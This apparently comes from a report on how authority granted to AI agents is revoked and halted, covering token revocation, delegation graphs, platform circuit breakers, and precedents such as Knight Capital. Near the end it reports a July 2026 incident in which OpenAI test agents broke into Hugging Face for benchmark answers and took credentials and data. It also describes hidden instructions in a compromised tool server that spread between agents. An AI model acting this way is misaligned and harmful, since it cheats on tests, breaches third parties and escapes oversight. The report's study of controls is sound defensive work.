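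Many online services issue credentials under OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a program use somebody's account without the password. An authorisation server gives the program an access token, which the program presents with each request. The server may also issue a refresh token, which the program can exchange for new access tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out how a program asks the server to invalidate either kind. The server first checks that it issued the token to the program making the request, so the buyer can't use this procedure to revoke the seller's tokens.

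Servers must support revoking refresh tokens, but they are only recommended to support revoking access tokens. If the buyer revokes the refresh token on a server that can't revoke access tokens, the agent can keep using its current access token until it expires. Revoking only the access token can be worse, because the server may leave the refresh token valid, and the agent can then use it to get a new access token.

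How quickly a revocation takes effect also depends on how services check tokens. Some check each token with the authorisation server, so a revocation takes effect at the next request. Others accept self-contained tokens, which carry their own permissions. This avoids a call to the server each time, but the service won't receive notice of a revocation unless someone has built a separate way to send it.

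A success reply from the server doesn't prove that the authority was withdrawn either. Lodderstedt and colleagues specify that the server returns the same success code whether it revoked the token or received an invalid one. If the buyer's software sends an outdated token by mistake, it gets a success reply even though the current token still works.

### The price of a short life

Short-lived tokens limit the damage when a revocation doesn't reach every service. Suppose an agent makes one payment a minute, and the payment service doesn't receive the revocation. With a 60-minute token, the agent could make up to 60 payments after the revocation, or about 30 on average. With a five-minute token, it could make at most five.

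But a ten-hour job then needs about 10 renewals with the longer-lived token and 120 with the shorter-lived one. If each renewal has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure rises from 1% to 11%. A failure halfway through an order can leave servers reserved that nobody can pay for.

Time is also a poor measure of exposure when agents work at different speeds. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) compares time limits with limits on the number of operations. In one of its simulated scenarios, an agent performs 100 operations per unit of time. A permission lasting 60 units would allow 6,000 operations, while a cap of 50 operations would run out in half a unit. A cap suits a fast agent, but a slow one could still have some of its 50 operations left weeks later, so it makes sense to set both limits.

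In another scenario, a compromised payment agent is at the top of a chain of three. Even the best strategy, sending revocations immediately, allowed an average of about 15 operations under outdated authority because messages took ten units of time to arrive.

Some designs tie an agent's credential to the agent that delegated to it. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes heartbeat-bound credentials, which stay valid only while the parent agent keeps proving that it is running. If the buyer shuts down its purchasing agent, any sub-agents lose their authority soon afterwards without anyone having to find them. However, a network fault can look the same as a shutdown and end work that should have continued.

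These choices can differ from one permission to another. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for distributed agent software, recommends short-lived permissions and live checks for high-risk actions. It would also record the longest delay the owner will tolerate before a revocation takes effect. In the server order, permission to ask about the delivery could safely last all week, while permission to pay could last a few minutes and require a check with the buyer each time.

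An agent's identity can last longer than its permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) favours a stable identity record with short-lived, narrow authority. It also keeps "suspended" and "retired" as separate states, so an owner can withdraw an agent's authority without deleting the record of what the agent did.

### A limit that the agent checked once

In Reid and colleagues' example, server maintenance problems stretch a negotiation over several days. During that time, a manager at the buyer's company corrects its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 in the access management system, but the agent doesn't read the limit again. The change of authority therefore fails inside the buyer's own organisation. Once the deal is closed, the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

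Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent seek confirmation before committing to the final deal and that the marketplace add a cooling-off period. They also propose that both agents first issue a structured statement of the terms, which a manager could check. In this case, it would have been enough for the agent to reread its limit just before committing, but a manager could still lower the limit between that rereading and the deal. Having the service that records the deal enforce the limit closes that gap, provided the service has the current figure.

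Delegation makes limits harder to enforce. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* doesn't let an agent give a recipient wider permissions, a broader scope, a larger budget or a later end date than its own. When an agent delegates to several others at once, their combined budgets must not exceed what it has left. Without this limit on the total, two agents with permission to buy one item can each stay within their own limit and together buy two, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* shows.

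When an agent's budget is cut, the budgets it has already given to sub-agents can exceed the new limit. The purchasing agent obeys the rule if it has $20,000 and gives two sub-agents $8,000 each. But if the manager then cuts its limit to $10,000, the sub-agents can still spend $16,000 between them. Someone has to find out how much each sub-agent has already spent or promised, then reduce their budgets too.

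### Which agents should lose their authority

An agent may receive authority from several others, so delegations can form a graph instead of a single chain. *VERA* (Verifiable Edge Revocation for Agents; Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) defines which agents should stop when somebody withdraws one delegation.

In the graph *G*, each agent is a node, and each delegation is an edge that points from the giver to the recipient. Certain nodes are roots, which everyone accepts as original sources of authority. An agent has authority if at least one path of valid delegations leads to it from a root, and reach(*G*) is the set of all such agents. Revoking edge *e* should stop exactly

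reach(*G*) minus reach(*G* without *e*).

These are the agents that had a path before the revocation and have none afterwards, because every path to them used *e*.

**Cutting too much.** Suppose the hardware seller S and another retailer R both authorise the warehouse firm's agent W to dispatch goods. W in turn authorises a carrier's agent L:

S → W, R → W, W → L.

S and R are roots, so reach(*G*) is {S, R, W, L}. If the seller withdraws S → W, the path R → W → L remains and all four agents are still reachable. The formula gives an empty set, so no agent should stop. Software that cuts the whole subtree below the withdrawn delegation would stop both W and L. This would end the other retailer's deliveries, even though that retailer had no part in the decision.

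**Cutting too little.** Now suppose the seller's company account S authorises its sales agent A, which authorises the seller's stock agent C, which authorises the warehouse's agent W:

S → A → C → W.

If the seller withdraws A → C, only S and A remain reachable, so C and W should both stop. But if the seller's software follows delegations only within the seller's own systems, it stops C but not W. W, the warehouse's agent, then keeps authority that nobody now supports and may go on reserving servers.

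**Withdrawing two delegations together.** In the first graph, suppose S and R both stop trusting the warehouse and withdraw their delegations at the same time. Removing either S → W or R → W alone stops no agent, because the other edge remains. Software that calculates the two results separately and combines them therefore stops no agent, although both W and L should stop because neither path is left. It has to remove both edges before it calculates which agents are reachable, or at least update the graph after the first withdrawal.

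Liu and colleagues tested this on 200 randomly generated graphs. They drew 39,991 sets of two to four delegations to the same agent and found that combining the separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sets. The figure depends on how they built the graphs, so it isn't an estimate of how often this would happen in business. The danger is greatest after a security incident, when several owners may cut off the same agent at once.

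For a graph of 2,000 agents, the calculation took about two milliseconds and checking the digital signatures took nearly half a second. When delegations cross company boundaries, getting a trustworthy graph is much harder than doing the calculation. VERA requires the giver to sign each delegation and the recipient's owner to sign a complete list of the delegations the recipient has accepted. Without that list, the seller could hide the other retailer's delegation and make it look as though W had lost all authority.

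To check the result, a firm still needs about two thirds as much data as the whole graph contains. The warehouse firm may not want to share that much, because the data could reveal its other retail customers to the hardware seller.

### What the replay study measured

Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each on the agent framework LangGraph, then turned the handovers recorded in the 500 traces into signed delegations. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had more than one authoriser, and in 8 combinations the sharing crossed from one deployer to another.

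They then replayed 1,960 withdrawals of a single delegation and compared several rules:

| Rule | Share of withdrawals with the correct result | What happened in the difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| VERA's formula | 100% | It kept the shared agent running in all 320 cases in which another authoriser remained |
| Cut the whole subtree | 35.7% | It stopped the shared agent in all 320 of those cases |
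| Cut only within one's own domain | 49.0% | It missed an agent in all 880 cases in which the revocation should have crossed a boundary |

VERA's perfect score is expected because Liu and colleagues used its formula to define the correct result. The study is more informative about how often the simpler rules depart from that result, and it shows that the signed records contain enough information to apply the formula. Rechecking every agent's authority against the complete graph also gave the correct result every time, so VERA's advantage over that method is that the checker needs less data.

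The 500 traces also provide less evidence than 500 independent runs would, because the repeats were deterministic. Liu and colleagues base their claims about the shape of the graphs on the 25 cells. They designed the workflows themselves, so we can't infer from the 13 cells with shared agents how common such agents are in practice. As a partial check, they extracted 47 graphs from 28 LangGraph applications by other developers, and 31 of the graphs had an agent with several incoming links. Those links show how the programs pass work along, which isn't always the same as granting authority.

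The study also does not test a rule under which an agent needs several approvals at once. If both the finance and purchasing departments must authorise a payment agent, it should stop as soon as either withdraws, but VERA's formula would let it continue. The design does not cover an owner who signs contradictory records. VERA also determines who should stop but does not deliver that decision to anyone.

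### When the revocation arrives but nobody enforces it

Delivery can fail without the sender noticing. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, studied tool gateways, which are checkpoints that allow or block an agent's calls to its tools. Two of the three also worked on VERA.

The test system had two receivers, each of which passed revocations on to four of the eight gateways. The researchers blocked the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, so it appeared to the sender to have worked. But the receiver's gateways continued to accept the revoked authority, and 112 of 225 test calls took effect. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in a second set of 30 on separate machines.

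The 112 calls were the ones the researchers had assigned to the blocked gateways, so the rate of nearly 50% comes from the design. The useful finding is that half of the gateways can still give full access despite an acknowledgement and a stored copy.

Liu and colleagues also tried this with an AI agent that chose its own next steps. Once every gateway had the revocation, the gateways denied all 31 of the agent's later calls. With the link blocked, the agent made 344 more calls, and 145 changes to files or databases took effect.

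They divide a revocation into six stages: the issuer records it, queues it and gets an acknowledgement, a receiver stores it, every gateway enforces it, and no forbidden effect occurs. They call a revocation complete only when there is evidence for the first stage and the last two. Even then, the result covers only the gateways, calls and period listed in advance. A buyer could apply the same test by asking the marketplace whether it is now refusing the agent's requests, rather than whether it received the notice.

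### Ending one owner's authority across several firms

Even when every gateway enforces a cancellation, queued messages, scheduled jobs and reservations remain. Zhu and Wang's fence rejects actions under a cancelled authority, and they built a larger procedure around it to establish what they call root-scoped quiescence. In this state, one source of authority, the root, can no longer cause any new protected action. Other work may continue, including work the same agents do for other owners.

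Suppose the root is the buyer's authorisation for the server order. The procedure begins with a **cut**, in which the buyer's system permanently retires the current version of the authorisation and refuses to issue or extend anything under it. At the same moment, the system makes a final list of the systems the order could have reached and the messages already sent under the old version.

The cut doesn't stop an action that is already on its way. Each provider, such as the bank or the warehouse firm, therefore has to install its own **fence** at the point where it accepts actions. Once the fence is in place, the provider rejects anything that arrives under the old authorisation. If the cut comes at 11:06 and the warehouse installs its fence at 11:08, it can still accept a dispatch request that arrives at 11:07. The warehouse then has to issue a receipt showing that it accepted the request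 before the fence was in place.

Messages in transit need to be tracked separately. The seller's system might report that it has nothing outgoing just before it sends a request, and the warehouse might report that it has nothing incoming just before the request arrives. Both reports are true, but neither includes the request. Zhu and Wang give each message a unique identifier and require exactly one recorded outcome: a listed system accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it expired under an enforced deadline.

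Zhu and Wang's procedure treats shared agents in a more complicated way than VERA does. If the hardware seller leaves and the other retailer stays, VERA's formula shows that the warehouse's agent may keep working, but not what should happen to the work it began for the seller. Under Zhu and Wang's procedure, each piece of work has a record of which authorisations would be sufficient and which one the agent used. A stock count that either customer could have ordered may continue under the other retailer's authorisation, but only after an explicit switch that leaves the job unchanged. The reservation for 20 servers has no other authorisation to switch to, so it has to end or be accounted for. The records can also represent work that needs two approvals together, which VERA's formula can't.

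Zhu and Wang call the three verdicts quiescent, not quiescent and indeterminate. The verdict is quiescent only if every listed system has installed its fence and all work and messages under the old authorisation are accounted for. A single open request at the warehouse makes the verdict not quiescent, even if other information is missing. If nobody has found anything live but the bank hasn't answered, the verdict is indeterminate.

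The verdict can stay "quiescent" even if the lorry leaves the next morning, which the buyer might not expect. This can happen if the warehouse accepted the dispatch request before its fence went up and needs no further permission. The procedure treats the delivery as part of the action already accepted, and reversing it would take a separate agreement.

### Tests on the researchers' own ground

Zhu and Wang tested their software on 17 cases and got the outcome they had specified for each. An action that a worker program had already scheduled still took effect after cancellation alone. It also took effect in the one run with a cut but no fence, because a cut by itself only prevents new authority. The fence rejected the action even after the system restarted and when a second program had loaded outdated records.

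The two cases with a missing fence or an unresponsive system correctly ended as indeterminate. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified.

VERA and the quiescence paper are both preprints, and each tests its method on its authors' own software and cases, though VERA ran on an existing agent framework. In the quiescence tests, the "actions" were only entries in a local file. The 17 matching outcomes show that the program follows its own rules in those cases. Zhu and Wang also prove that the procedure never wrongly declares quiescence, but the proof assumes that the list of systems is complete, the fences work and the providers report honestly.

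Those assumptions are hard to meet in the server order. The warehouse would have to record which customer's authority each job relies on, install a fence when a buyer it may never have dealt with asks for one, and issue signed receipts. It would do this work mostly for the buyer's benefit. A large bank might offer this to all its customers, but a small warehouse probably has little reason to.

Better software on the buyer's side can't replace this cooperation. If a provider won't list its open work or install a fence, a warehouse that has dropped the order can look the same from outside as one that is about to dispatch it. Zhu and Wang conclude that the only sound verdict is then "indeterminate", and it may stay that way permanently.

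The buyer still has to decide when to place the corrected order for 12 servers. If it waits for the warehouse to confirm, it may get them late, but if it orders them immediately, it may end up with 32.

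## Stop powers in shared infrastructure

The marketplace can halt the buyer's agent and the seller's agent at once because every message between them passes through its systems, though it can't see into the warehouse's queue any better than the buyer can. It can also notice faults that no single owner would see. If the seller's agent promises the same 20 servers to four customers, each customer sees an ordinary order, while the marketplace has a record of all four.

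A platform can stop activity at four widths:

| What it stops | In the server market | Who else loses by it | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A session | Messages between one buyer and one seller, and the deadline if the rules allow it | Nobody outside the order | The reservation and the bank's hold on the money |
| An account | Everything the seller's agent is doing for all its customers | Customers whose orders were sound | The seller's trade on other marketplaces |
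| A class of transactions | All server orders above $10,000, or all orders that agents place | Honest traders in that class | Other goods, or purchases by people |
| The whole market | Every order | Everyone | Whatever has already left the platform |

To halt agents without also halting people, a service must be able to tell them apart. Chan and colleagues propose agent channels, which keep agents' traffic to a service separate from other traffic. A marketplace with such a channel could close the channel for ten minutes while human customers kept shopping.

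### Choices behind a halt

**Trigger and evidence.** A halt can start with a complaint from an owner, an alarm from monitoring software, a decision by the platform's staff or an order from a regulator. Software is the fastest, but when faults are rare, most of its alarms will be false. For example, if 10 of a marketplace's 10,000 agents are faulty, a monitor that catches 90% of faulty agents and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones will flag 9 faulty agents and about 100 sound ones. Roughly 92% of the flagged agents will have done nothing wrong. That error rate is tolerable if a flag only holds new orders for a few minutes, but not if it closes the account.

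A narrow halt hurts fewer bystanders, but an owner with several accounts can escape it. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to about 17,000 people, an average of nearly 90 each. A platform that can't connect accounts to owners may have to halt a whole class of transactions to stop one owner.

It makes more sense to notify a seller when the halt begins than in advance, because an early warning gives a dishonest seller time to move its money. The seller's counterparties should be notified at the same time, because they need to know whether to keep waiting. The notice should state what has stopped, for how long, and what the recipient still has to do.

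**Resumption and appeal.** *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on groups of interacting agents, proposes that the system resume full operation only after someone has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. It also calls for a safe way to resume when the interruption proves unwarranted. A two-week appeal is of little use to a seller whose offers expire tomorrow, so the platform needs a quick review of the halt as well as a slower review of the seller's conduct.

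*AllPath* (2026) describes a trading system with a circuit breaker designed to restrict its AI agent without stopping it. The agent revises its own strategy, and in one phase of the trial many of the revisions took effect automatically. If the account had fallen too far below its peak, the breaker would have made those revisions wait for a person's approval, and only a person could have reset it. The breaker never tripped, so it hasn't been tested in practice. The trial did give some idea of the delay that human approval can cause, since a nightly revision had to wait until the next morning.

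**Paying for mistakes.** The platform may have an incentive to stop too little or too much. If it earns a 5% commission, halting the server order costs it $900, while letting a fraud through may cost the buyer $18,000. If every fraud hurts its reputation but it owes nothing for a mistaken halt, it will stop too much, like any party that bears little of the cost of stopping.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents deposit a stake before taking on high-consequence tasks. The stake would go to an insurance pool or to the injured party if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence. This makes the agent's owner pay for harm, but it doesn't compensate an owner whose agent the platform halts by mistake. The platform would have to put up money too to cover those mistakes.

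It also matters who decides that a stake is forfeit. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes separating the bodies that write the rules, carry out the work and judge the results. The sanctions are suspended payments and lost stakes. Separating these roles is sensible, since a marketplace that both accuses a seller and keeps its deposit has a financial reason to accuse. However, Ruan's organisation, the NetX Foundation, has an interest in the proposal because the design relies on NetX's own blockchain and token.

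### How electronic trading stops

Stock exchanges have handled fast software from competing owners for decades, and they have stops at several levels. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known as RTS 6, is the EU's standard for investment firms that trade by algorithm. It calls for checks before an order goes out, real-time alerts during trading, and further controls on market and credit risk afterwards.

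**The firm's own switch.** Article 12 of RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue it is connected to. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. In *Kill functionality* (2017), ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, calls an effective switch essential for managing risk and keeping the market orderly.

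The switch withdraws only "unexecuted" offers, meaning those nobody has accepted, so completed trades stand. A purchasing agent's owner could copy the part about identification by keeping a list of every open task on every marketplace, with the name of whoever authorised it. Without that list, the owner has to find the tasks before cancelling them.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), adopted in 2010, requires a broker with access to an exchange to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, that look wrong in price or size, or that appear to be duplicates. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, so a customer can't switch them off.

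*Your Agent Says Yes* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents in a simulated market. A "wallet gate" checks each action an agent proposes and can block it before it reaches the exchange. For the server buyer, the natural place for such a gate is the payment service.

RTS 7, the companion standard for trading venues, appears in the handbook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*. Under Article 18, a venue must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders when the member asks because it is technically unable to delete them itself, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or when the market operator or a regulator has suspended trading. The article also provides for the venue to cancel or revoke completed transactions when its own trading system or volatility controls malfunction.

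The provision for a member that can't delete its own orders would be useful in an agent marketplace. If the buyer's software had frozen at 10:03, before the warehouse reservation, the buyer could have telephoned the marketplace and had it cancel the order. The marketplace would need a way to check who was calling.

**Halts triggered by prices.** US exchanges also have halts that don't depend on anyone's identity. For most large US stocks, trades must normally stay within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the market is stuck at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes on all exchanges. A larger halt covers the whole market when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls far enough below the previous day's close:

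| Fall in the index | Level, if it closed at 6,000 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | A 15-minute halt, if it happens before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | 5,220 | Another 15-minute halt, if it happens before 3:25 p.m. |
| 20% | 4,800 | Trading ends for the day |

The exchanges stop everyone for a short time that the rule sets in advance, and nobody has to prove a fault or find a culprit.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

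On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest US stock traders, had no working stop mechanism of its own. The SEC's 2013 order against the company describes what happened that morning.

Knight had installed new code on its order-routing system, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still contained a function that the firm had not used since 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched it on. When the market opened, the old function began sending orders and didn't register that they had been filled, so it kept sending more.

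Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million.

Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight also had no written procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so its engineers tried to repair this one while it was trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function there as well and increased the losses.

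The other layers didn't protect Knight. The market access rule was already in force, but it relied on brokers to build the check themselves, and Knight hadn't. The SEC later fined the firm $12 million for breaking the rule. The market-wide halt wasn't triggered because the S&P 500 fell by only about 0.3% that day. Afterwards, the exchanges cancelled trades in only the six stocks whose prices had moved furthest, and Knight bore the losses on the rest.

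The Knight case suggests that owners should disconnect their agents first and diagnose the fault later. It also supports having platforms set limits that don't depend on a member's competence. An exchange that had capped Knight's total position could have cut the firm off within about a minute, without knowing anything about the eight servers.

### Where the comparison with agents fails

An order on an exchange is a standard message in one central book, so deleting it leaves almost nothing behind. The server order has entries at the marketplace, the warehouse and the bank, and only the first belongs to the platform. An exchange's kill function is therefore much closer to a complete stop than a marketplace's would be.

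Everyone in finance can also watch an index, and a 7% fall in it is easy to measure and hard to dispute. An agent market has no comparable measure of a wave of false promises about delivery, or of customers' data passing to the wrong firms. Its operator has to choose indirect signs, such as message volume, that also rise when business is good.

Exchange members are licensed firms with known addresses and capital, whereas an open marketplace may admit agents whose owners it can barely identify. A 15-minute trading halt doesn't change the stock itself, but a delivery agent stopped for that long may leave a lorry outside a locked warehouse.

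Trading agents built on large language models can also be too slow to react to a crash. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examined published designs for such agents and found that one of them, TradingAgents, took more than four minutes to reach a decision. The paper recommends a separate fast path for preset safety actions that don't wait for the model. It also advises that an agent that breaches a limit should halt rather than sell its holdings, because forced sales can push prices down further. The server seller has a similar choice between freezing its open orders and having its agent hurriedly cancel all of them, including the sound ones.

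### Circuit breakers for agent markets

Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers that trip on signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group's unusual control of a resource, or the rate at which agents create new tools. The mildest response would raise transaction costs or limit the request rate for particular agents or parts of the market. The most severe would pause all non-essential agent activity. An automatic halt would also send the case for analysis.

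In the server market, if a seller's agent suddenly opened 500 sessions, the marketplace might first make it wait a second between messages. If the surge continued, the marketplace could freeze new orders from that seller, and then the whole server category if other sellers' agents began to do the same. Each step gives the staff more time but prevents more people from trading.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper by Tomašev and others, concentrates on who should decide. It proposes AI overseers that watch the market and enforce basic rules. They can pass a case to an automated adjudicator, which places a temporary hold on an account or transaction and collects the records. Only the most complex, novel or serious cases reach human experts. This uses people where their judgement is most useful, but most holds would begin and end without a person reviewing them. Tomašev and colleagues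 warn in *Distributional AGI Safety* that a capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the people who check it.

Reid and colleagues apply tiered breakers to failures that arise even when no single agent is broken. Their example is a market with a few sellers and many shopping agents. One seller cuts its price slightly, and all the agents switch to it at once. The surge in demand leads the seller to raise its price again, so the agents all move to the next seller, and the cycle repeats. A breaker that measured how many agents switch at once could slow them down. Mandatory delays between a decision and its effect would damp the cycle before a breaker was needed.

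In another of their examples, sellers' agents learn to keep prices high without communicating, and the marketplace automatically suspends them from trading when its monitoring detects matching price rises. This case is harder to automate because prices also rise together when a chip factory burns down. Suspending every hardware seller that week would stop hardware sales completely during a shortage. A limit on further price rises, followed by a quick review, would be a safer automatic response.

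### Should the triggers be secret?

Reid and colleagues say that the conditions that trigger a breaker must be opaque to participants, so that their agents don't game them. Tomašev and colleagues would likewise withhold details of the monitoring from all agents in the market. Stock exchanges, by contrast, publish the thresholds for their price-based halts, including the 7% threshold.

*AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing agent economies, illustrates what published limits could be. Its guardian software allows an agent at most 40 tool calls per task and each part of a task at most 120 messages. It also freezes an agent whose reasoning departs from its mandate by more than a set amount, two standard deviations by default. Human adjudicators set these limits. Publishing them lets owners plan for them, but it also helps cheats evade them, for instance by splitting one job into two tasks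 to get 80 tool calls.

Another reason to hide a threshold, this one from finance, is that traders who know it may rush to trade before a halt. In Avanidhar Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994), traders fear that a halt will keep them from trading, so they trade earlier as the price approaches the threshold. This can make prices swing more and the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect.

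China's stock market in January 2016 looks like an example of a trading halt making a fall worse. A new rule halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and ended it for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market fell 5% soon after opening, and when trading resumed, the fall reached 7% within a couple of minutes. The whole session lasted less than half an hour, and the authorities suspended the rule after four trading days. But prices were already falling before the halt, and the two thresholds were close enough that the market could have crossed both on an ordinary bad morning.

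The US market-wide halt stopped trading four times in March 2020. An industry working group that reviewed those days for the exchanges found no significant magnet effect. The exchanges were assessing their own mechanism, but the result suggests that a published threshold doesn't necessarily cause a rush to trade before it is reached, particularly when the next threshold is much further away.

Secret rules also have weaknesses. If a marketplace slows any agent that sends more than some hidden number of requests per minute, between 1 and 1,000, an owner can find the number in about ten trials by halving the range each time. An owner who uses a new account for each trial may never be noticed. Honest owners, who don't probe, would not know the limit. They also can't properly contest a halt if they aren't told which rule applied, and a platform with hidden rules can favour its own sellers without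 anyone noticing.

Hiding the threshold does not remove the motive to rush either. Agents that know a halt is possible, but not when it will happen, may leave at the first sign of trouble.

The advice to hide triggers is therefore too general. It suits fraud detection, where a cheat who knows the exact pattern can avoid matching it. For caps on spending, messages or use of a shared resource, the platform wants agents to stay below the limit, so it should publish the limit. For halts across a whole market, the platform could publish a range, such as 80 to 120 cancelled orders a minute, and draw the actual threshold at random each day. In every case it can publish how long a halt lasts, who may lift it and how to appeal, since none of this helps a cheat avoid detection. An independent auditor could check whatever the platform keeps hidden.

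### What payment schemes and registries can suspend

Payment networks have the most developed suspension powers that agents now encounter, because they already had them for cards. Reid and colleagues report that, besides Mastercard's Agent Pay, Visa and Stripe have launched payment services for agents. Agent Pay uses tokens, which stand in for the card number. A bank can suspend one token while the card and its other tokens keep working, which is how it disables payments from a lost phone without replacing the card. The bank can likewise suspend an agent's token to stop its purchases without affecting the cardholder's own.

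The suspension takes effect when someone next asks the network to approve a payment with that token. At 11:06 it is too late, as is revoking the buyer's own credential, because the bank has already set the money aside.

Stripe's shared payment tokens, introduced in 2025, are a narrower credential. According to Stripe's documentation, each token works for one seller, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry date, and its issuer can revoke it earlier. If the buyer had issued a token with a $10,800 limit, the 20-server payment would have been impossible. The limit is more dependable than revocation because it doesn't require anyone to notice a problem in time.

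Registries have a weaker power. The official MCP Registry, a public directory of tools that agents can connect to, removes malware, spam and illegal content. Under its 2025 moderation policy, it marks a removed entry as deleted but generally leaves it readable, and the operators of other directories that copy the list decide whether to drop the entry. The registry's maintainers expected those directories to refresh about once an hour. Developers can appeal a removal by opening an issue on the project's public GitHub page.

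Removing a tool from a directory makes it harder to find but doesn't switch it off. An agent that connected before the removal still has the address and can keep using the tool. Reid and colleagues therefore want registry operators to quickly send revocations to the agents' own software, and tool publishers to sign their releases so that an agent can check what it is about to run.

Identity credentials are even harder to withdraw when no central provider issues them. According to Reid and colleagues, nobody can reliably tell everyone who might check such a credential that it is no longer valid. Current systems instead use credentials that expire quickly, which work poorly for long-running agents.

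A marketplace can usually suspend an account on its own systems immediately, subject to its contract with the owner. The owner needs to know beforehand whether suspension also cancels open orders, whether the other party is notified, and how long a review takes. A seller that earns most of its income through one marketplace should probably care more about the length of the review than about how quickly the marketplace can suspend its account.

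### Halts across several platforms

Reid and colleagues describe a popular tool server that an attacker has compromised. The server returns the data agents expect, with hidden instructions inside. Some agents follow the instructions, others pass them on in their summaries, and within hours agents are following them at dozens of organisations that have no dealings with one another.

The registry can delist the tool, but agents already connected to the tool keep using it. A marketplace can suspend the affected agents, but they may continue elsewhere. A payment network can block their tokens but not their messages. To stop the spread, all of these operators would have to act at about the same time and then restore their records to compatible earlier states.

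Each part has a precedent. US exchanges halt together because the SEC approved common rules that bind them all. Software registries already withdraw bad releases, and computer emergency response teams coordinate work on security incidents across companies. Reid and colleagues find that no standards body has brought the operators together to assemble these parts for agents, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for the interruption itself. A marketplace that halted thousands of sound orders because of a fault in someone else's registry could face claims from all the orders' owners. If it did nothing, it could say that the fault was not its own. Each operator therefore has a reason to wait for another to act first.

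As a modest first step, operators could share warnings and each decide what to do about its own systems. Chan and colleagues include incident reporting in the infrastructure that agents need, and agents could file some of the reports themselves. Warnings are slow to take effect if people have to read them, but responding automatically spreads mistakes. If five platforms each raise a false alarm in 1% of months, independently of one another, and each automatically copies any other's halt, a false alarm would stop all five in about 5% of months. Waiting until two platforms have raised the alarm lowers this to about 0.1%, but gives a real attack more time to spread. Waiting also prevents fewer false halts if several platforms use the same model for monitoring, since they may all make the same mistake.

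Restarting would need coordination too. If the marketplaces reopen before the registry has removed the compromised tool, the agents can pick up the instructions again. If the payment networks reopen last, agents will make deals they can't pay for. Nobody currently has the authority to decide the order in which these services reopen.

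## Stopping an agent that another party controls

A platform can halt only agents that work through it. Suppose an unknown agent reaches the warehouse firm directly over the internet and keeps reserving servers that it never pays for. The firm can immediately block the agent from its own systems. To stop the agent from running at all, the firm has to identify someone who controls the agent's program, model or machine and get their help.

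### What the affected firm can do alone

| Measure | What the warehouse firm needs | How the agent can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse connections | A way to recognise the agent's traffic, such as its internet address | It returns from another address |
| Revoke access | A list of the accounts and keys the agent has used | It uses a credential the firm hasn't found |
| Isolate systems | Authority to take part of its own service offline | It works elsewhere, with any data it has already copied |

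Blocking an internet address works well against an agent that stays on one machine. But if the agent moves to a new machine every ten minutes and the warehouse firm takes fifteen to notice and block each address, every block comes too late. The firm could block all traffic from the cloud company that rents out the machines, but that would probably block honest customers' agents too. It could also require an account for every reservation, though it would lose some new customers.

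Revoking access has a similar side effect when the agent uses somebody else's login, because it also locks out the rightful user. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent had collected 14 working Hugging Face credentials that were exposed on the public internet. The company can revoke only the exposed credentials it knows about. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it revoked those it had identified, began replacing its own secrets more widely and advised users to replace their access tokens.

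Hugging Face also closed the flaws that had let the agents in, removed their foothold and rebuilt the compromised machines. When it published this account on 16 July, it named no owner and didn't know which model the agents ran on. A victim can therefore remove an agent from its systems without finding the owner, but doing so doesn't recover data the agent has already taken. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an agent downloading a private 731 MB file through an application on an outside cloud service. That evening an agent downloaded the same file again through the server that supplies software packages inside OpenAI.

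### Who could act at Hugging Face, and when

The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. They went to Hugging Face to look for the answers. Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

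| July 2026 | What happened | Who could stop what |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | First action in Hugging Face's reconstruction | OpenAI could have ended the agents but didn't know of the attack |
| 11–12 July | The agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers and gain administrator-level access | The same |
| 13 July | Last action in the reconstruction | Hugging Face, on its own systems, once it had detected the intrusion |
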